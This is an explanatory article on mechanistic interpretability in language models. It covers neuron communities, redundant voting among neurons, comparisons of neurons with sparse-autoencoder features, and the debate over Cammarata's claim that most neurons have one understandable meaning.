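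After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 75 per cent. Without the community, it is "crucial", with 33 per cent, which has the right meaning but doesn't fit the article "an". Removing the six neurons does more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in their layers, possibly because the other neurons promote words such as "crucial" for their meaning, which causes errors when no neurons favour words that begin with a vowel.

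Some predictions hardly changed without the six neurons, such as "example" after "to give you an". That phrase is probably enough to determine the next word.

### Redundant voting

To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of them on 100 prompts where the community had passed. They set all other neurons in the six layers to zero, except the always-on ones.

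| Neurons kept, by layer | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is by far the most effective on its own, but the other five do almost as well without it. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, in which neurons contribute unequally to the same result and can partly replace one another.

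This kind of voting follows from adding up scores. Suppose words beginning with a vowel are initially 4 points behind words beginning with a consonant, and each of six neurons adds 2 points to the vowel words. With all six neurons, the vowel words lead by 8 points and have a probability of 99.97 per cent. Their probability is still 99.8 per cent with five neurons, but falls to 50 per cent with two and 2 per cent with none. Removing one neuron at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that none of them matters.

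*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes this problem in terms of logical gates. If either of two components is enough on its own (an OR gate), disrupting one at a time in an intact model can't reveal both. Restoring one at a time in a disrupted model can reveal both, but it misses components that work only together (an AND gate). Testing every subset covers both cases, but the number of subsets doubles with each added neuron, reaching about 4.4 trillion for a community of 42 neurons.

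Some communities are less redundant. One community of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as "Delta" when a file called "Delta.exe" has been mentioned. When Shilov and colleagues removed neuron 6134 in layer 23, the mean KL rose from 0.05 to 7.37. If the model had been certain of the right token, a KL of 7.37 would mean that the token's probability had fallen to about 0.06 per cent. The neuron may be less critical in the intact model, because in this experiment the MLP neurons outside the community in its layers were off and could not compensate. The community may process what induction heads retrieve, but Shilov and colleagues did not test this.

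### What other communities do

Most communities have fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers, though some extend over about 15. These examples show the range:

| Behaviour | Neurons | Layers | End of prompt | Top prediction | Without the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 9, from 0 to 29 | "put into five envelopes so that there" | are | is |
| Recognize a plural -s | 9 | 7, from 0 to 6 | "Finally, some NGOs" | are | leaders |
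| Add | 8 | 18 and 19 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | three | four |
| Multiply | 42 | 18 to 21 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 | 43 |
| Complete "each other" | 6 | 5, from 12 to 29 | "farmers often come together to help" | each | their |
| Suppress "fraction" | 2 | 29 | "we could conceivably give" | fractions (21%) | fractions (74%) |

Without the community for plurals, the model treats "NGOs" as singular, since "some NGO leaders" would be a normal phrase. The community for "each other" promotes "each" only when that phrase is likely to follow. The addition community lies in the same part of the model as the 28 addition neurons. The multiplication community also matters for prime factors and converting kilometres to miles.

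### How much text do they cover?

Shilov and colleagues count a prompt as "explained" if at least one community passes all three tests on it. Passing in a single layer is enough, so "explained" means much less than it seems to. Stricter requirements give lower figures:

| Requirement | Share of new prompts |
|---|---|
| At least 1 layer | 10.3% |
| At least 4 layers | 8.7% |
| At least 12 layers | 3.3% |
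| At least 1 layer, with at most 16 neurons in the community | 6.7% |
| At least 8 layers, with at most 16 neurons in the community | 2.5% |

In a smaller run with a million prompts, the real communities covered 9.94 per cent of prompts by the one-layer standard, and random groups covered 2.91 per cent. To make the random groups, Shilov and colleagues took communities that explained at least one prompt and shuffled their neurons within each layer. The shuffled groups therefore contain many neurons that are influential individually, which may be why they cover as many prompts as they do. The difference of seven percentage points is a better measure of what the grouping adds than the full 10.3 per cent. A shuffled group would presumably be much less likely to pass in twelve layers at once.

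Some of the remaining 90 per cent of prompts also have small groups of important neurons. A prompt can count as explained only if removing some tested set of layers changes the prediction by a KL of at least 0.7, regardless of what the neurons in those layers do. The search may also have missed communities. The best single value of γ covered 5.7 per cent of prompts, so almost half of the total coverage depends on combining several divisions of the graph. But going from six values of γ to 14 added less than 0.1 percentage points, so finer tuning of this step would not help much.

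The scoring method matters more. When Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by activation alone, coverage fell to between 2.5 and 2.7 per cent, slightly below that of the shuffled groups. Ranking by gradients alone gave 6.3 per cent. All eight scoring methods they compared were based on activations and ordinary gradients, so it is unknown whether RelP would find more.

The poor results for activation alone suggest that a group of neurons that are active together often can't account for a prediction. Other studies have used activity to find broader groups. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) clustered sparse-autoencoder features that tend to be active on the same text, and found large "lobes", including one for code and mathematics. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) divided neurons into "experts" that are usually active on different inputs, and reports that disturbing an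 expert affects its function. It also found that these groups become stable early in training, before the functions of individual neurons do.

*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off ten functional networks, containing less than 2 per cent of the neurons, impaired GPT-2 and two newer models. Switching off random neurons had little effect. In some cases the models could no longer produce coherent text, so at least some of these neurons may be more like the always-on neurons in Llama than like a community with a specific function.

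### Types of behaviour and their depth

To find out what the communities do, Shilov and colleagues had a language model, gpt-5.6-terra, classify the 5,281 communities found with γ = 256 that explained at least ten new prompts. For each community, they gave the model up to 100 of these prompts, with the predictions before and after removing the community.

| Class | Example | Share of communities | Share of the prompts they explain |
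|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | Completing "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing a token | Holding down "fraction" | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | Closing a parenthesis | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | Promoting football vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing word fragments | Turning "arch" into "archives" | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | Copying a file name | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | Choosing a vowel after "an" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
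| Other | Varied or unclear effects | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Communities for common phrases are the most numerous, but a grammar community explains about seven times as many prompts on average. There are many fixed phrases, each fairly rare, whereas a grammatical word such as "an" is common in most text.

The retrieval and computation class includes arithmetic, copying from the text and recall of facts, the behaviours that circuit studies usually examine. It accounts for less than 0.2 per cent of all prompts, since communities found with γ = 256 cover only 5.7 per cent of prompts and most of what the search finds is much more mundane.

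Shilov and colleagues speculate that it is worth reserving a few of a model's neurons for a behaviour that is frequent and has to be exact, like closing a parenthesis. They didn't test this, and frequent behaviours are also easier to find by counting coincidences.

The labels are uncertain. A generated description of a community can fit it badly, as Huang and colleagues' audit showed for explanations of individual neurons. The model's instructions also included estimates of how often two of the 23 labels should apply, about 5 and 1.5 per cent of communities, based on a hand review of 1,378. The class sizes therefore partly reflect the researchers' own estimates. The coverage figures depend only on the tests, so the labels don't affect them.

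The classes are concentrated at different depths. Neurons that complete word fragments are most common in layer 0, with a second peak around layers 15 to 17. Retrieval and computation neurons peak around layers 17 to 22, grammar neurons are more concentrated from layer 18 on, and token suppression neurons are mostly in the late layers. This fits other evidence that early layers join word pieces and late layers suppress particular tokens. The six neurons in the community for "an" are an exception to the grammar pattern, since they lie between layers 2 and 14. Leaving out layers 30 and 31 probably makes token suppression look rarer than it is.

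### What the search can miss

All the scores and interventions apply to the last token of the prompt. In "2+5=", for example, neurons at the "2" and the "5" may prepare the operands for neurons at the "=", but the search can't link these earlier neurons to the later ones.

How much this leaves out depends on the layer. *ADAG* (2026) measured how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct contributed to the score of the correct next token in 100 web documents. More than half of the time, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most was at a token before the last one. In later layers, the top neuron was closer to the last token. Factual recall is especially likely to be left out, because early MLP layers add a subject's attributes at the subject's position, usually well before the end of the prompt, so the low share for retrieval may be partly due to the method.

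The Leiden algorithm also assigns each neuron to only one community for a given γ, so a neuron that helps with both "an" and "each other" would be missing from one of the two groups. Pooling the results for several values of γ allows some overlap, but only between communities found at different values. Shilov and colleagues found that the communities also depended on which texts they used to build the graph.

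A community that passes the tests may still contain more than one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this for circuits by mixing two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored −0.17 for faithfulness on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks use largely different mechanisms. A single circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, so a researcher judging by faithfulness alone could have taken it for one mechanism.

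A single task can involve several mechanisms. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found using questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai, Geva and Yao therefore propose grouping examples by their attribution scores before looking for circuits. This method would suit the multiplication community, whose 42 neurons might include separate groups for products, prime factors and units.

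The links in the graph have no direction, so they don't show whether one neuron uses another's output. The neurons in a community could carry out successive steps of a computation, or they could all write similar vectors. The neurons for "an" don't form a strict chain, because the one in layer 14 restores most of the prediction without the five earlier ones, and those in layers 5 and 12 do so without the one in layer 14. For copying, the effect of removing neuron 6134 fits either arrangement. The neuron is in the community's first layer, so it could produce a signal that the later neurons need, or it could write most of the answer itself.

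## Are neurons the right unit for describing the computation?

Tracing circuits through neurons, or grouping neurons into communities, makes sense only if individual neurons are reasonable building blocks. As Arora and colleagues note, most of the field believes they are not, so researchers usually trace circuits through features learned by a second network. In 2026, several researchers argued for going back to neurons.

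### The case against neurons

One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, but there are many others. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions several from ResNet50, another image classifier. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. In a small language model, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

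If the meanings really are unrelated, we can't tell from a high activation which of them applies. The neuron's connections are just as hard to interpret, because a later neuron that takes input from the cat-and-car neuron may depend on its response to cats, to cars or to both. According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), such neurons were a major obstacle to reverse-engineering InceptionV1 one neuron at a time. Superposition would explain the mixtures, but it would also mean that a layer can spread one operation over hundreds of neurons, so that no single neuron represents it.

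The largest early test was OpenAI's 2023 study, which scored GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons by the correlation between predicted and real activations. The scores averaged about 0.15, and only 1.7 per cent were above 0.7. A correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half of the variance in a neuron's activation. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* says this result strengthened the belief that models put unrelated ideas into the same neuron. But low scores could also result from GPT-4 writing poor descriptions or predicting the neurons' activations inaccurately.

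Newer automated methods can still find several meanings per neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system of language models that splits a neuron's description into single conditions and then groups similar ones into clusters. Without its refinement step, the system found an average of about five clusters per neuron in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. For example, a neuron might have one cluster for causation and another for the use of prepositions.

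### Features, weight components and sparse weights

A sparse autoencoder replaces a vector x from inside the model with a list of feature activations f, from which it tries to rebuild x:

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x ≈ W_dec f + b_dec

The function g is often ReLU, and most entries of f are zero. For example, an autoencoder might represent the residual vector at "dog" as 3 × "animal" + 2 × "pet", plus a small error. Each feature is a property that is present to some degree. These features describe the model's state at one point but not how the model got there, so researchers have to trace how features at one point affect those at another. A transcoder feature describes a step from input to output, because the transcoder is a substitute for the whole MLP layer.

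*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that autoencoders separated the meanings of some polysemantic neurons in that model. This doesn't show that the meanings are unrelated, because an autoencoder with enough features could also split a neuron for dogs into spaniels and terriers.

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead of the activations. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple components, each of which reads one direction v and writes one direction u:

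Wx = u₁(v₁ · x) + u₂(v₂ · x) + …

The components must add up to the original weights, and as few of them as possible should matter for any one input. Small extra networks estimate which ones matter. Training then multiplies each supposedly irrelevant component by a random number between 0 and 1 and penalizes any change in the model's output. For example, if a component stores a fact about Paris, weakening it should not change the output on a text about cooking.

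The neurons of an MLP layer provide one such decomposition of its writing matrix. Each neuron contributes a component in which v picks out that neuron and u is its writing weight. Parameter decomposition also lets v combine many neurons, and it can divide up attention weights too. Bushnaq and colleagues tested it on small artificial networks whose mechanisms they already knew, so their results are only weak evidence about language models.

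Another option is to train a model that is easier to describe in the first place. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) trains transformers on Python code with almost all of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. One example it traces is how a model closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks of either type, and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. Circuits for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. But weight-sparse models take far more computation to train to the same quality, and an ordinary model may close the string in some other way.

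| Unit | Basic operation | What researchers have to train |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Compare the residual stream with one or two directions, apply a nonlinear function, write one direction | Nothing |
| Autoencoder feature | Represent one property of the model's state | An autoencoder for each place they study |
| Transcoder feature | Read one direction and write another, in place of the MLP layer | A transcoder for each layer, or one across layers |
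| Weight component | Multiply the input by one simple part of a weight matrix | The components and the networks that estimate their importance |
| Neuron in a weight-sparse model | The same as for any neuron, but with few connections | A new language model |

### Doubts about learned features

Whatever an autoencoder fails to reproduce is left in an error vector that has no interpretation. Arora and colleagues also list splitting and absorption among the drawbacks of learned features. In splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one feature, such as "plural noun", with several narrower ones, such as "plural animal" and "plural tool". In absorption, a feature for words that begin with S might stay inactive on "snake" because a separate feature for snakes activates instead. The label "begins with S" is then wrong, but the mistake is easy to miss. Researchers following a model through training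 would also have to keep retraining the autoencoder, whereas the neurons are there from the start.

Many researchers were disappointed with learned features by 2024 or 2025, according to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a survey on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Different teams had found different features in the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might be active on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion.

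When researchers trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, the usual average scores did not clearly distinguish the resulting features from those of trained transformers. A random network has learned nothing, so a good score doesn't show that a feature is part of a learned computation. One proposed explanation for the similar scores is that the input text already contains many sparse properties, such as which word is present, and that a random network largely preserves them. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but the average score doesn't show which ones.

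It is also not obvious that autoencoders improve on neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody had quantitatively compared how distinctly the two respond to different concepts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a related comparison of the two on modern interpretability benchmarks. ("Key-value memories" are the MLP neurons.) They scored similarly, with autoencoder features slightly ahead in some respects and neurons in others. They also picked out different features, so autoencoder features are not just a cleaned-up version of the neurons.

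### Verb agreement with 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoder features in a different way, by asking how many of each a circuit needs. They used a standard benchmark for subject–verb agreement with four types of sentence:

| Type | Beginning | Verb | Changed beginning | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |
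| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |

For each type, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the units in Llama 3.1 8B, then tested circuits of the highest-ranked units on other pairs. Earlier work had found that circuits of neurons were much larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by changing the method in two ways.

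The first change was to use the activations of the MLP layer's neurons (14,336 in this model) instead of the entries of its output vector (4,096), which earlier comparisons had used. A single neuron typically writes to nearly all of the output entries, so preserving its effect takes thousands of them. Switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the activation function. The output vector is part of the residual stream, whose axes have no special role. If we rotated the residual stream, along with every weight that reads from it or writes to it, the model would make the same predictions. Rotating the readings inside the MLP layer can change the result, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns the readings (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate them by 45 degrees, they become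 (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating them back gives (1, −1). The neurons' axes are therefore part of the computation. This makes training more likely to line up meanings with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

The second change was to rank the units with RelP instead of integrated gradients. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. RelP closed the gap. It improved the feature circuits only slightly when the autoencoders were trained on MLP outputs, and not at all when they were trained on the residual stream.

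On the order of 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 brought faithfulness and completeness close to their ideal values. These numbers count a neuron once for each token where it is used. The findings also held when Arora and colleagues ranked the units without using the changed sentences, which matters because most real text has no changed version to compare with.

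The comparison seems fair to the autoencoders, since their circuits could include the error vector as a single unit. But it covers only one family of autoencoders for this model and one task, choosing between two verb forms in template sentences. A small circuit also isn't necessarily understandable. Each of the 200 neurons keeps its real activation, so the circuit would work just as well if nobody knew what the neurons respond to.

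### Cammarata's essay

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons have an understandable meaning. He had helped establish the opposite view by co-authoring a well-known 2020 study of InceptionV1 and starting OpenAI's work on automated explanations. He now thinks researchers, including himself, misread the classic evidence for superposition.

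His main example is the cat-and-car neuron. He thinks it detects V shapes, which appear in both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that pool tables also activate it, but a snail's shell and a dobermann's face don't. Cammarata reports finding more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

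This contradicts an older account of the evidence. The Effective Altruism Forum post *what are polysemantic neurons* explains how to test for a shared property. If the neuron detected "sleekness", for example, images generated to activate it should also include snakes and ferrets. The post reports that researchers had run such experiments on neurons like this one and found only cats and cars. If the neuron responds to flames and pool tables, those experiments missed something. But people can find a common property in almost any short list. Lipstick and wild boar tusks, for example, are both pointed. A more convincing test would be to have someone else choose a large set of new images and see how well "V shape" predicts the neuron's response to them.

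Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that has learned to detect one thing comes to detect related things too. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. Another neuron responded mainly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to strings in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random letters and digits. The Base64 strings decoded to "pr" words, and the Bengali text translated to "pr" words too. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these examples and much of the essay in *I Can See Everything*.

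Recursive generalization and superposition both predict that a neuron will respond to several things. Under recursive generalization these things should be related, whereas under superposition they only need to be unlikely to occur together. The path from "iy" to "do it yourself" fits recursive generalization well. The Pythia neuron that responds to "prime factors" and to German words beginning with "Schönhe" looks more like superposition, unless there is a connection that nobody has noticed. Newgas's small networks computed thousands of ANDs with 1,000 neurons, so training can produce superposition. Cammarata claims that it is rare enough in real models for researchers to ignore.

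Some neurons may also have a single meaning for which people have no ready word. Cammarata describes one that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative, and reports that neurons for such feelings and social cues are among the most common. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a direction that tracks entropy. To a researcher who knows little thermodynamics, the direction would seem to respond to a strange mixture of things, although it represents one concept.

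### From 1.7 to 90 per cent

The essay's most widely quoted figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with gated neurons. These figures are for "poles" rather than neurons. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and a pole is presumably one of these signs, together with the text that produces it.

| Audit | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
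| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | 1.7% had a description with a score above 0.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% had one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | About 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood |

Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and thinks larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognize. Mowshowitz warns against reading the figures as a rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent. The two audits of GPT-2 XL measured different things, although they used the same model and the sampling error with 500 neurons is only about four percentage points.

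A neuron with exactly one meaning can still fail the 2023 test. Suppose a neuron is active only on dates, with activations of 10, 2, 1, 1 and 1 on five dates and 0 on five other words. Given the description "dates", GPT-4 might predict the same activation for every date and 0 for the other words. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations would be only 0.52, well below 0.7, because the description doesn't explain why one date activates the neuron so much more than the others. The 2026 audit would presumably count this neuron as having one main meaning.

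It also matters whether we count poles or neurons. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main job in only 81 per cent of neurons. Even those neurons may have two unrelated jobs, one per pole. GPT-2 XL's neurons have no strong negative pole, because they use GELU, which never goes below about −0.17. Some of the increase is probably real, because today's language models are much better than GPT-4 at finding a common theme. To measure how much, someone could score the new descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons with the 2023 method.

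### Labels and the computation

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he objected that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata partly anticipates this objection in the essay, proposing to treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network groups things that are similar in its own representation. This is a reasonable way to study why the meanings belong together, but "one main job" is a much weaker claim than "one meaning", because almost any neuron has one job if the label is broad enough. The same neuron could have one job in Cammarata's audit and five clusters in an analysis like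 that of *NeuronScope*.

Requiring the label to predict the neuron's activation prevents this, since a vague label would predict badly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues apply this requirement in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), the essay's technical companion. According to Shilov and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, the companion provides evidence of sparse neuron computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gives concise descriptions that predict strong activations. This answers Nanda better than the audit does, at least for strong activations.

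Weak activations can together matter as much to the layer's output as strong ones. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 and 400 others have activations of 0.5, and their writing weights all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The strong neuron contributes a vector of length 10, and the weak ones together contribute a vector of length √(400 × 0.5²) = 10. In this example, labels that cover only strong activations would miss half of the layer's output, measured by squared length. Cammarata acknowledges some use of low-level activations, but we don't know how much of the computation depends on them.

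Labels that predict activations imperfectly also leave a surprisingly large error in the output. If the writing weights have equal lengths and are at right angles, and a label's predictions correlate with each neuron's activation by ρ, the typical error in the output is √(1 − ρ²) times the output's normal variation:

| Correlation for each neuron | Variance explained | Error in the layer's output |
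|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 49% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 14% |

In a model with dozens of layers, each layer would also receive errors from earlier layers. Labels could therefore be good enough for a person to recognize what nearly every neuron is about but far too imprecise to reproduce the model's predictions. The same applies to labels for autoencoder features.

Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they know everything it does, Hindustan Times reports. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Both labels would be correct, but researchers could not tell from them what the two neurons do together. This already happens in much simpler cases such as arithmetic, where several neurons that each favour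 a wrong number can together produce the right answer.

Cammarata responds to the difficulty of partial explanations by aiming to explain the whole network. He expects the work to get easier as it progresses, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword. He also thinks a concept such as deception will turn out to consist of many finer parts, which researchers could miss if they looked only for "deception". Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) notes that he presents the essay as a working hypothesis and separates his observations from more speculative expectations. He calls some parts highly speculative, including the idea that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs.

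Most existing tests of neuron circuits keep the real activations of the selected neurons, so they can't show whether labels are enough. These include the tests of the 200 neurons for verb agreement and of the communities that Shilov and colleagues found sufficient within certain layers on about a tenth of prompts. A direct test would replace the activations with values predicted from the labels alone and measure how much the model's predictions change. Researchers could start with the 200 neurons. If the model still chose the right verbs in new kinds of sentence, the labels would contain what the circuit needs for that behaviour. Extending the test to all neurons in a layer would show how much of the layer's ordinary computation the labels capture.
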